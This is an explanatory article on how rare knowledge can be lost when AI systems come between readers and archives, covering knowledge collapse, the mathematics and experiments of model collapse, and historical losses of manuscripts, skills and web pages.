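# Loss of Rare Knowledge When AI Systems Mediate Archives and Memory

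## What rare knowledge is and how AI comes between it and its readers

Rare knowledge, or long-tail knowledge, consists of facts, skills and perspectives that appear in few records or that few people hold. The term "long tail" comes from statistics, where a chart of how often each item in a large collection occurs usually shows a few very common items and then a long, low tail of items that occur once or twice. The boiling point of water is among the common items, while the tail includes the year a flood destroyed a village bridge, a minor sect's reading of a verse and the way boatbuilders in one harbour caulked their boats.

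For most of history, people found rare knowledge by asking someone who had it or by finding the document that recorded it. Many now ask AI systems, which learn partly from text that earlier AI systems wrote. Some researchers worry that this favours what is already common, so that rarely recorded material falls out of use and eventually becomes inaccessible. Another worry is that this narrowing of knowledge could contribute to lock-in, where one set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and very hard to change.

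Facts, perspectives and skills are lost in different ways. A single document can preserve the date of a flood for centuries, even if nobody reads it. A minority perspective is harder to preserve, because an opponent's summary can outlast the original texts. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, gives the example of Basilides, an early Christian teacher whom modern readers know only through texts that denounce him and sometimes misrepresent him. A perspective can also be rare in writing even though many people share it, if those people seldom publish. Practical skills are the hardest to preserve in writing. A recipe rarely conveys how the dough should feel, and people who stop practising a skill forget it. In the simulation in *Use it or lose it*, Neanderthals lit their campfires from wildfires. The practice died out more often than it lasted, and memory decay was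 a critical reason.

### How a language model learns and answers

A language model is a program built on a network of billions of adjustable numbers, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next fragment (a word or part of one). For each passage, the program assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers so that the fragment that actually came next would have scored higher. After trillions of these adjustments, the model can write fluently and reproduce much of what the text contained. Because the procedure adjusts the numbers each time a statement appears instead of storing each fact separately, a statement that appears only once may leave hardly a trace compared with one that appears in ten thousand documents. Peterson cites a 2023 finding by Kandpal and colleagues that models recall frequent facts better and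 struggle with the many rare ones.

Developers then train the model further in a stage called post-training, often on human ratings of its answers. This shapes its tone, what it declines to discuss and which of several true answers it gives first. When someone asks a question, the model writes its reply one fragment at a time, picking each according to the probabilities it has learned, usually with settings that favour more likely fragments.

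Many products add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the web or a document collection when a question arrives and gives the passages it finds to the model, which writes an answer from them. This lets the model use a document it never learned. But the document has to be in the search index and rank high enough for the software to pick it, and the model can still leave out what it says in favour of a point that several other sources agree on.

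### One remedy, from the valley to the chatbot

Suppose that people in one mountain valley treated burns with a salve of larch resin and tallow, and that around 1790 a priest copied the recipe into his household book. No other record of it exists.

The priest could easily have not written the salve recipe down. Much of what villagers knew about plants was never recorded, and even his recipe leaves out how long the women who made the salve kept it on the fire.

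The book then has to last. It can rot, an heir can burn it, or it can reach an archive and be rejected during appraisal, when the archive decides which records to keep and which to destroy. Had the recipe appeared on a local newspaper's website instead, its survival might depend on the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library whose Wayback Machine stores copies of web pages. AI has already made that kind of survival less likely. In 2026, heise online's *Fighting AI training* reported that the Nieman Journalism Lab at Harvard had counted more than 340 local news sites that restrict the Internet Archive's access because they fear the stored copies will be used to train AI.

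Even if an archive keeps a household book that contains a recipe for a burn salve, a reader looking for the recipe may not find it. Scanning costs money, and a text search can't find words in a scan that hasn't been transcribed. The catalogue may list the book only as "household book, 18th century", with no mention of the salve.

If a volunteer does put a transcription online, a crawler (a program that follows links and copies pages) has to find it before it can enter a training collection. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archives feed many such collections, publishes about 2–3 billion web addresses a month, according to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026). The paper also cites audits of what the archives exclude by design and of demographic skew in the collections that developers build from them. It is hard to know how much any crawl misses, because nobody has a list of all web pages.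 *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) uses the overlap between 15 crawls of German university websites from 2013 to 2021 to estimate that a crawl caught on average 46% of the pages within a crawler's reach, while about 27% of addresses turned over each year. Each crawl stopped at roughly 100 million records and none was meant for AI training, so the 46% doesn't describe any model's data. Still, a volunteer's page about one valley probably has fewer links pointing to it than a large university's site does, so a crawler may be more likely to miss it.

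Once the recipe is in the training text, it is a few dozen words among trillions, and the model may not retain it. Even if it does, someone who asks how people used to treat burns will probably get honey and cold water, because those answers are more likely. That is the better reply for someone with a burn. Peterson makes a similar point about lists of languages. Ranking them by number of living speakers would suit many users but not a historian, who may care about languages that no longer have speakers.

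A reader who gets a fluent reply sees no sign that anything is missing, so she doesn't write to the archive. If she then writes an article about folk medicine from that reply, she leaves out the salve, and a later model may train on that article.

### Destroyed, neglected, unexpressed

People can mean quite different things when they call knowledge "lost", and evidence of one kind of loss is often little help in judging another.

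Knowledge is destroyed when no record of it survives and nobody remembers it. If the priest's book burns, no later technology can recover the recipe, though somebody may discover the same mixture by experiment. A practical skill can be destroyed when its last practitioner dies, even if a museum still has the things she made.

Neglected knowledge still has a record, but nobody finds it or looks for it. Examples include uncatalogued books and scans that no search engine lists. One curious reader may be enough to reverse the neglect, as long as the record lasts, but nobody pays to preserve records that nobody wants. Peterson notes that Christian communities at times promoted canonical texts while they neglected or banned others, and a handwritten text that scribes stop copying is on its way to destruction.

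A model can also learn something without producing it in ordinary answers. A more specific question or different post-training may bring it out, which makes this the easiest loss to reverse, provided someone suspects there is something to ask for. But developers retire models, and if the original text has disappeared by then, the knowledge is lost too.

Even if a model never learned the recipe, nothing is lost while the book exists and people consult it. But if they consult only the model, the recipe becomes neglected. So a chatbot's failure to mention the salve could have almost any explanation, from a burnt book to a badly worded question.

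### Knowledge collapse and model collapse

Neglect of knowledge can lead to further neglect, a process that Andrew Peterson of the University of Poitiers calls knowledge collapse. He defines it as the "progressive narrowing over time" of the set of information available to people, along with a narrowing in the "perceived availability and utility" of different sets of information. This can also happen through several layers of technology, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article that drew on AI-edited encyclopedia entries.

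The part about perception matters most here. An archive may be open and have its catalogue online, but if everyone thinks the trip is too costly or not worthwhile, its holdings are, in Peterson's view, useless. The word "progressive" also matters. If the public ignores the same rare material for decades, there is a gap in its knowledge, but the gap counts as collapse only if it keeps widening.

Model collapse, a more technical concept, is the decline that occurs over a series of models when each trains at least partly on text from the one before. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023. Any finite sample of a model's output will by chance contain few or none of the rarest items. The next model therefore underestimates how common they are, and its own output contains fewer still. Late in the process, a model's output can narrow until it no longer resembles the original data.

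Model collapse and knowledge collapse can happen separately. A laboratory can produce model collapse without anyone outside forgetting anything, and knowledge collapse could happen even with a model that had learned every manuscript in Europe, if its users accepted the most common answer and looked no further. Peterson adds that a model can't choose its training data, whereas people who see that rare knowledge is worth having can seek it out. He explores this choice in a simulation. The two processes may still reinforce each other. People who stop seeking out rare knowledge also stop writing about it, so they supply less fresh data, meaning new text that people wrote about the world. Models trained on what remains then give their users even less reason to suspect that other knowledge exists.

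### Losses before AI

The written record was full of holes long before anyone trained a model on it, and in a few places researchers have measured them.

Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, estimated how much heroic and chivalric fiction, such as the romances of King Arthur, survives from the Middle Ages in six European languages. They used a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, treating each work as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting. They listed 799 works in 3,648 manuscripts, with 326 of the works surviving in only one manuscript and 143 in exactly two. If so many works survive in a single copy, a good number must have lost every copy. The Chao1 estimator calculates a minimum for the number lost by squaring the number of works seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. That gives 326² /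 (2 × 143), or about 372 lost works, for an original total of about 1,170.

By this estimate, some 68% of the works survive but only 9% of the manuscripts, of which there were once about 40,600. Both percentages are upper limits, because the method estimates minimum losses. A larger share of works survived because many existed in several copies, and survival also depended on how evenly scribes had spread copies across works. Medieval French literature was large, but many of its works had few manuscripts each, and Kestemont and colleagues estimate that 54% of its works survive. In Irish, where copies were spread more evenly, the figure is 81%. English has the lowest figure, at 39%. Some of the missing works may yet turn up, since the method can't distinguish a burnt manuscript from one that lies uncatalogued in a library. The estimates also cover only one written genre, and household remedies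 may well have survived at a lower rate.

The best-known case of lost practical skills is Tasmania, though it is contested. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that the islanders then lost a series of valuable skills, probably including fishing and making bone tools and cold-weather clothing, until their toolkit came to about 24 items. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, one for every fifteen in layers 4,000 years old, and none in later layers.

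In his explanation, each learner imitates the most skilled person in the group and typically falls short by an amount α, while luck and mistakes scatter the results with a spread β. The average skill of a group of N learners then changes by −α + β(0.577 + ln N) each generation. Below a certain group size, this sum is negative and the skill decays. The break-even point is about 227 learners if α is six times β, and about 616 if it is seven times β. An isolated population can therefore lose its hard skills while keeping its easy ones.

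In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject both the model and the history. They say archaeologists know of only one type of artefact that Tasmanians stopped making, the bone point, which was easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The islanders kept weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes, which is harder. The researchers also doubt that learners in such societies copy the best practitioner, since field studies mostly show children learning from their parents. By their count, six of eight studies that tested population size alongside other explanations found no link between population size and cultural complexity.

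Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that a little copying of successful people is enough for the model to work, and that the relevant number is how many people share know-how with one another, which a census doesn't measure. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper. Henrich himself had acknowledged a doubt about the fishing, because the fish bones may have come from the guts of butchered seals. In 2023, *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* still described the link between population size and toolkits as "highly debated". Tasmania therefore provides one well-attested loss and a possible mechanism, but no rate of loss to compare with that of the manuscripts.

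Loss is better measured on the web. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) tested just under a million pages that Common Crawl had collected between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, a quarter of them no longer existed, including 38% of those from 2013. Pew counted a page as gone only if it returned one of nine error codes that leave little doubt, so the true figures may be higher.

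A page that has gone offline can still be read if somebody kept a copy. In the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), Sawood Alam checked a larger Pew collection of 5.4 million addresses against the Wayback Machine. About 26% were dead, but the Wayback Machine had copies of more than half of those, which left about 10% of the whole collection with no copy there and no live page. Another 18% were still live but had no archived copy. Losses were greater among older pages. Of the pages from 2013, 38% were dead, and the Wayback Machine held well under half of those, so more than a fifth of all pages from that year were missing from both the live web and the Wayback Machine. The results for recent years look better than they should because the Wayback Machine has taken in recent Common Crawl data, which is also the source of Pew's sample.

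These figures count addresses, and the text of a vanished page may still exist elsewhere. They also leave out pages that Common Crawl never found, so the volunteer's transcription of the priest's book could go offline without being counted.

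## Mathematical models of training on model-written text

Mathematicians who study model collapse usually replace the language model with one simple enough to solve exactly. In the simplest case, the model is a table of how often each item occurred in its training data, and it produces text by drawing items at random with those frequencies. The next model in the lineage (the series of successive models) then makes its own table from that text. Each table records its training data without error, so items disappear only through chance in the sampling.

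### Why rare items disappear first

Suppose a share p of the items a model writes are about the larch salve, and the next model trains on n items of that output. Each item has a 1 − p chance of being about something else, so the chance that none of the n items is about the salve is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million and n is a million, the salve appears once on average, but there is a 37% chance that it doesn't appear at all. For a remedy that appears 100 times on average, that chance is about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

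An item that drops out can't return, because the next model gives it a frequency of zero. But luck can also go the other way and leave two or three copies of the salve where there was one. To follow it over several generations, let q(k) be the chance that it has vanished by generation k, with q(0) = 0. One copy leaves j copies in the next generation with probability e⁻¹/j!, and the salve is gone by generation k + 1 only if the lines that descend from all j copies die out within k generations, which has probability q(k)ʲ. Adding this up over every possible j gives

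q(k + 1) = exp(q(k) − 1).

The chance of loss is therefore about 0.37 after one generation, 0.53 after two, 0.63 after three and 0.84 after ten.

Each occurrence of a word in the original text starts a separate line of copies, and the word is lost only when every line has died out. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the time a model takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to the number of times the word occurred in the original text. By their formula, a word that occurred 100 times has a 3 in 100 million chance of vanishing by generation 10 and a 14% chance by generation 100. The chance reaches 50% at around generation 286.

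Items that start with one copy still average one copy in every generation, even as most of them vanish. If only 16% survive to the tenth generation, the survivors must average about six copies each. The process therefore removes most rare facts and makes a small number of them more common than they ever were among people, rather than making every rare fact slightly rarer.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the loss of rare items early model collapse. In the counting model, late collapse ends with a single item filling the whole output, and each item's chance of being the survivor equals its share of the original data. The paper adds two sources of error that the counting model leaves out. A model may be too simple to represent the data, and its training procedure may not find the best fit.

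### Repeated bell curves

Models based on counting suit words and facts, but for quantities that vary continuously, such as shades in an image, theorists use the Gaussian, or bell curve, which has a mean (its centre) and a standard deviation (its spread). Each generation draws n values from the current curve and uses their mean and standard deviation to define the next curve.

The mean of n random values never falls exactly on the true mean, so the centre shifts slightly at random in each generation and gradually drifts away from its starting point. The spread also fluctuates, but its changes multiply. A fall of 20% followed by a rise of 20% leaves 96% of the original, and after enough of these changes nearly every lineage has almost no spread. Suresh and colleagues show that the probability that the spread still exceeds ε after k generations is at most (σ₀/ε) exp(−k/(4n − 1)), where σ₀ is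 the initial spread. The collapse takes proportionally longer with larger samples.

Average error can be a misleading guide to what happens in a typical lineage of models. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, consider a case where the mean is known and each generation estimates only the variance, a measure of spread, from n samples. After T generations, the average squared error of that estimate is proportional to (1 + 2/n)ᵀ − 1, which grows without limit. Yet the probability that the variance is close to zero approaches 1. The average grows because the variance becomes very large in a few lineages, while the typical lineage loses its variety.

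Narrowing a bell curve makes values far from the mean much rarer. About 1 draw in 370 from a bell curve lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the standard deviation halves and the mean stays the same, only about 1 draw in 500 million lies that far from the mean.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the wandering mean or the shrinking spread does more damage. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this growth comes from the wandering mean. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, considers total information loss instead and finds that the two contribute equally. It also finds that estimating the spread in each generation,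 as practical models must, makes degradation twice as fast as when the spread is known. For rare knowledge the shrinkage is probably worse, since a curve that has moved but kept its width still produces as much variety as before.

### When more data stops helping

Developers plan their training around scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as its training data grows. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) worked out how such a law changes when the training text comes from a model that has lost the tail of its distribution, where the rarest facts are. They rank facts from most to least common and assume that the frequency of the fact at rank i is proportional to 1/iᵝ, a common pattern in language. Their learner memorises facts and answers correctly whenever it has seen the fact before.

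With β = 3/2 and constant factors left out, the learner's error after T human-written examples is 1/∛T, so eight times as much data halves it. If the examples come from a model that never produces anything beyond rank k, the error is about 1/∛T + 1/√k, and more examples don't reduce the second term. For k = 1,000, the error levels off at around 3% after some 32,000 examples. The cut-off can come from the sampling luck described above or from settings that make a model favour likely words. Each further generation adds another such term, so the error grows linearly with the number of generations.

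A small share of human text can eventually restore the scaling law. If 2% of the examples come from people, the plateau lasts until about 1.6 million examples, after which the error falls again as if the learner had trained only on the human examples. But Dohmatob and colleagues prove this only for questions with one right answer, as in arithmetic. A language model must learn how probable each continuation is, and a mixture of human and truncated text gives it the wrong probabilities however large the mixture gets. Their simulations still showed a weaker recovery.

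They also considered a developer who buys curated rare material to fill the gap. If the material begins right where the model's output ends, the plateau disappears. If it begins at rank 2,000 when the output ended at 1,000, they call the purchase "worthless", because the missing facts in between keep the average error high. That verdict depends on weighting each fact by how often it comes up. The learner still gains the facts beyond rank 2,000, which is what matters to someone looking for the salve.

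The same group reached a harsher conclusion later that year. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied linear regression, which estimates how an outcome depends on several quantities, using a mixture of real data and synthetic data that follow a somewhat wrong relationship. When data are plentiful, the error is about

σ²d/n + s²c²,

where σ² is the noise in the data, d the number of quantities, n the number of examples, s the synthetic share and c² a measure of how wrong the synthetic data are. A larger n shrinks only the first term. This is the basis for their warning that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. At 1%, however, the floor is one ten-thousandth of c², compared with a quarter of c² at 50%. "Collapse" in this sense means that the error stops falling, and it may stop at a level nobody would notice.

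The two papers assume different faults in the synthetic data, which helps explain why clean data correct the problem in one but not the other. In the memorising model of *A Tale of Tails*, the synthetic text omits facts but contains no false ones, so a single human-written example can supply a missing fact. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the synthetic data conflict with the real data, and what the model learns falls between the two. If the analogy holds for language models, articles that leave out the salve would do less lasting harm than articles that say the valley treated burns only with honey.

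### Keeping the original data

In the counting and bell-curve models, each generation trains only on the previous model's output. Critics reply that nobody builds language models this way, since the old text is still available when a new model comes out. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, instead train each generation on the original real data plus everything that earlier models produced. For linear regression, they prove that the error then stays below a fixed limit however many generations pass, whereas the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old.

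The error stays bounded because each new batch makes up a smaller part of the pool. By generation i, the new batch is 1/i of the total, so its random errors shift the fit by 1/i as much and add 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, so after any number of generations the error is at most about 64% higher than that of a model trained once on the real data. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the result beyond linear models.

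If each generation trains on a larger dataset than the last, but all of the data comes from the newest model, the error still grows without limit, though only logarithmically.

In the counting model, accumulation preserves the priest's salve recipe because it never leaves the pool. But if no model repeats the recipe, its share falls from one item in a million to one in ten million once the pool has grown tenfold, and a real language model may not learn it. The theorem is about average error, which can stay low while rare details vanish. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something like this when they trained image models on photographs of faces. With accumulated data, the generated faces still varied in their main features, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories.

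Developers may also train on only part of the accumulated data. Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, examined this middle case and found gradual degradation. An item left out of one generation's training data can return in a later generation's, as long as it is still in the pool.

Lost knowledge can also return through fresh data, because somebody may write about the salve again. Borkar (2025), in *A Theoretical Basis for Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, shows that the long-run outcome is different if any outside source, however minor, keeps contributing samples. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, prove that models trained only on synthetic data are certain to collapse, and that developers who add real data still have to limit the synthetic part. In the Gaussian case, *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done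 About It* finds that, for the same total amount of real data, a constant share in every generation always beats one that tapers off.

Even with fresh data in every round, a rare group can keep its share of a model's output while its typical members disappear. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, derive the exact distribution of the number of rare examples in each new training set. This number is the sum of three random counts: one from fresh data, one from the previous model's output and one from output with added noise. In a test on images of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had blurred the real bags and caused the classifier to label other garments as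 bags. Similarly, the number of texts about Alpine folk medicine could stay steady while the actual remedies disappeared from them.

### Eight definitions

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three concern the model's average error on real data: it rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. Four concern what the model produces: its variety shrinks towards zero, whole clusters of the data vanish or blur together, rare items disappear, or the model generates things that the real data would never contain. The eighth is a change in the scaling law.

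Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it counted any increase in error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only unlimited growth. They took the result as evidence that the model had avoided collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues then weighed each paper by how closely it matches the way leading laboratories work. They assume that computing power, dataset size and data quality keep increasing, and that synthetic data accumulate alongside real data while the real share declines. Under these conditions they expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error, but they do expect models to lose real tail data. They can't say how much or how fast, and they warn that the harm often falls on minority groups.

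Rylan Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so his judgement that accumulation is the realistic case isn't independent. But it seems sound, since older text mostly stays online when new models are trained. A larger gap, which Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge, is that nobody has linked the definitions that don't rest on average error, including the loss of rare items, to whether data accumulate or get replaced.

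### How long total collapse takes

Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate that the counting model reaches total collapse, with only one item left, after an expected number of generations proportional to D × H. Here D is the number of items each model trains on, and H is the entropy of the original data, a measure of variety that equals ln N for N equally common items. Since public human text comes to roughly a quadrillion word fragments, they conclude that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse.

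The entropy factor seems to overstate the time to collapse when there are many kinds of item. All the items in a generation descend, through copying, from a single ancestor about 2D generations earlier on average, however many kinds there were at the start. Suresh and colleagues likewise put total collapse at around D generations, without an entropy factor. With a quadrillion fragments, collapse is still far too slow to matter.

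Rare items disappear long before total collapse. If a collection starts with a million different items and each generation trains on a million draws, total collapse takes about two million generations, but about 84% of the items are gone by the tenth generation and 98% by the hundredth. An item's survival depends on how many copies of it there are, so a larger collection protects the salve only if it contains more copies of the recipe.

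### Models that train on each other

Developers also train on text from other companies' models, so it is too simple to assume that each model learns only from its predecessor. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) studied models that all learn from one another. Their results suggest that this can improve the models' performance while making them more alike.

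Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, allow any pattern of models training on one another's output, and draw an arrow from each model to those it helps train. Natural data and models that no longer update count as stable sources. A model is unstable if it keeps learning but no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source. They prove that every unstable model collapses, and so does every model that a chain of arrows reaches from an unstable one. A model collapses when its error grows without limit relative to what it would be with the same amount of real data.

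If three models train only on each other, and a fourth trains on real data and the output of one of the three, all four collapse, even if most of the fourth model's data are real. Yet a model that never sees real data stays stable if it learns from a model whose own sources are all stable. Adding a single training link can make a whole network collapse. In one example, a frozen model supplies training data to four others, one of which also receives real data. If the frozen model starts to learn from one of the four, all five collapse.

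This condition is stricter than "add some real data", but it may seldom apply in full, because a model trained on the open web nearly always gets some new human writing. A stable source can also be incomplete. A frozen model that never learned about the salve is still a stable source, and a model trained only on its output will have the same gap.

### What the proofs assume

The counting model treats text as independent draws from a fixed list. A real recipe shares words and ideas with other recipes, so a language model might reconstruct it from similar ones, or might fail to learn it even from ten copies. The counting model also produces items at the same rate as they appear in its training text, whereas chatbots usually favour likely wording. That bias should make rare items vanish faster than in the figures above. Xu and colleagues prove that bias in the fitting speeds up collapse. Without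 bias, a lineage that trains only on synthetic data can keep its error bounded if the sample size grows faster than in proportion to the generation number, but substantial bias requires even faster growth.

Most of the proofs also assume that model-written text enters the training data unfiltered, which no careful developer would allow. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that error grows exponentially without enough real data, but that a model can prevent this by filtering its output according to its own confidence. Such a filter seems unlikely to help preserve rare knowledge, since a model is likely to be least confident about what it has seldom seen. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which filtering against local references removed mainly the rare parts of the overall data.

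Finally, the proofs assume that the world doesn't change. Wu and colleagues, for instance, have every model estimate the same fixed population. But people keep producing new rare facts, and old records disappear, like the dead web pages in Pew's sample. Accumulation protects only text that somebody has kept. The large laboratories have their own copies of much of the older web, but a newcomer has to work with what is still online. None of these mathematical models includes a supply of fresh data that shrinks as people come to rely on AI, although the theorems with more hopeful results depend on that supply.

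## Experiments that train successive models on their predecessors' output

To test the theory, researchers train short lineages of real language models, each on the output of the one before, and measure what each generation loses. Because each generation requires another round of training, and each lineage has to be run several times to rule out chance results, researchers use models thousands of times smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

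### The 2024 Nature experiment

In the best-known experiment, published in Nature, Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 fragments and had the model continue each block with 64 more. They trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process for nine generations.

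Each generation's score was its perplexity on Wikipedia text held back from training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A score of 34 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely fragments. OPT-125m scored 115 before training on the real articles and 34 after. Later generations got worse by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, perplexity rose only slightly.

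In one example, the prompt was a passage about medieval church towers. The first model continued it with muddled sentences about revival architecture, the fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that this counts as collapse under most definitions. In the results they examined, from a 2023 version of the paper, perplexity rose and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level, so the error didn't grow without limit. They don't think the results show a loss of rare items either. In their view, the results count as collapse only because later models produced some text that the first model would never have produced.

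The experiment doesn't settle whether rare items were lost. Perplexity is an average over all words, and the drift towards text to which the first model assigned high probability would be expected if rare content were disappearing. But Shumailov and colleagues didn't count which words or facts survived. They also generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing at random, so unusual wording had little chance of reaching the second generation.

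### A formula for what a lineage keeps

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, does count what survives, and starts from a formula for what to expect. Take one unit of knowledge, such as a word or a person's address. Fresh text supplies it to the next generation with probability φ. If fresh text doesn't, the previous model's output may still pass it on, with probability σ, provided that the previous model had it. The world may also have changed in the meantime, with probability u, so that the copy is out of date. If K(t) is the share of such units that generation t holds correctly, then

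K(t + 1) = φ + (1 − φ) σ (1 − u) K(t).

After many generations, the share settles at φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)). Suppose that fresh text supplies 40% of rare items in each generation (φ = 0.4) and that copying preserves 80% of what the previous model held (σ = 0.8). If no facts change (u = 0), the share settles at about 77%, nearly twice what the fresh text supplies on its own. If a tenth of the facts change in each generation (u = 0.1), it settles at about 70%, and the models give outdated answers for about another 6%, according to a companion formula. Without fresh text, the models eventually lose all the rare items unless copying is perfect and no facts change.

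The ideas behind both kinds of loss come from research on cultural evolution. Henrich attributes the loss in Tasmania to imperfect copying, and the idea that faithful copies go out of date comes from a 1988 model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers.

### Rare words in Darwin's text

For the first test, Le used a trigram model, a simple program that picks each word mainly based on what followed the previous two words in its training text. The first generation trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each later generation trained on the same amount of text, except in the lineage that kept everything. Le counted a word as rare if it was not among the 1,000 most frequent. The table compares the rare words in the training text after 12 generations with those in the original training text, which is set to 1.00.

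| Training text of each new generation | Rare words in the fresh part alone | Rare words after 12 generations | Growth in perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model's output only | none | 0.20 | 7.7 times |
| 10% fresh | 0.15 | 0.49 | 2.8 times |
| 30% fresh | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.6 times |
| 50% fresh | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.3 times |
| All past text kept | none | 1.00 | 1.3 times |

A 10% share of fresh text contains only 15% of the rare words on its own, but the lineage holds 49% because words from earlier fresh batches survive several rounds of copying. Lineages that started from *Moby-Dick* came within 2 percentage points of all these coverage figures.

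The 1.00 is unsurprising because it counts words in the training text, and nobody deleted any of that text. The model's perplexity still rose by about 30%, so keeping the old text didn't keep the model as good as the original, even though it bounds the error in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theorem.

The counting model from the mathematical work, with fresh text added, predicted coverage to within 0.03 in every generation of the lineages that mixed fresh and copied text. Le didn't fit any of the model's numbers to the results. Chance in the sampling therefore explains nearly all of the loss in these simple programs.

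Le started each generation of OPT-125m from Meta's original weights (the values of the parameters) and trained it on Wikipedia text. Without fresh text, the lineage still had 59% of its rare words after ten generations, compared with the 33% predicted by the counting model. This is probably because Meta's weights already contained many of these words, so every generation started with them. A much smaller network, which generated text one letter at a time and was trained from scratch in each generation, had only 4% left after six generations. It misspelled most rare words in the first generation.

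To check the explanation, Le used abstracts of computational linguistics papers from 2023 to 2026, which Meta couldn't have trained its model on, and included 30% fresh text in each generation's training data. In later generations, the model assigned about 38% less probability to rare words in human-written abstracts, and about 19% less to frequent words, than a model trained only on fresh text did. When each generation started from its predecessor's weights instead of Meta's, the shortfall for rare words reached about 56% and was still growing when the experiment ended. This is better evidence than the word counts because it shows that the model itself loses rare words faster than common ones.

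### Two thousand invented people

Le first relaxed the proofs' assumption of an unchanging world by drawing each generation's fresh text from a later part of the two books. To cover 80% of the current rare words, the models needed about 30% fresh text when the source text stayed the same and about 45% when it changed completely in every generation. The models were missing new words, but the old words had not become false.

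To study facts that become false, Le invented 2,000 people and assigned each to one of 50 cities, then had some of them move between generations. The training text used 16 different phrasings, such as "X lives in Y", to state where people lived. The 200 most prominent people appeared hundreds of times in each generation's text, and the 1,000 most obscure appeared about once each.

When nobody moved, OPT-125m named the right city for 55% of the people if it trained only on fresh text. With 30% fresh text, it was right for 19% if each generation restarted from Meta's weights and 65% if each generation started from its predecessor's weights, because training then added new facts to those the weights already stored.

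Inherited weights therefore helped with the invented people and did harm with the abstracts, probably because of what Meta's weights contained. Those weights held a lot of general vocabulary, which was gradually lost in repeated training, but nothing about the invented people, so each restart from Meta's weights erased every address that the lineage had learned.

When 40% of the people moved in each generation, accuracy with inherited weights fell from 65% to 28%, and the model named a former city of residence for another 21% of people. With restarts, accuracy fell from 19% to 12%, and 8% of answers were outdated. Training only on fresh text kept accuracy at 53% and outdated answers at 3% or less. An outdated answer may do more harm than a missing one, because it gives the reader no reason to look further.

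For lineages that restarted, Le's formula, with φ and σ measured in the unchanging world, predicted accuracy and outdated answers for the less prominent people with an average error of under three percentage points. It describes inherited weights poorly, since fresh text can overwrite an old address directly.

Researchers disagree about whether it is more realistic for each model in an experiment to start from its predecessor's weights. *SIGMA* (2026) describes this as the realistic case and also found that models contract much faster when weights carry over. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, no leading model had started from its predecessor's weights.

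### Keeping the likeliest half

Developers seldom train on everything a model writes. They can generate more than they need and keep what looks best, so the selection rule matters. In one set of OPT-125m lineages, Le generated twice as much text as needed and kept the half that the model assigned the highest probability. After ten generations, 5% of the rare words remained, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half, which was about the same as with no selection. The filtered lineage's writing had also become repetitive, with 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words against 940.

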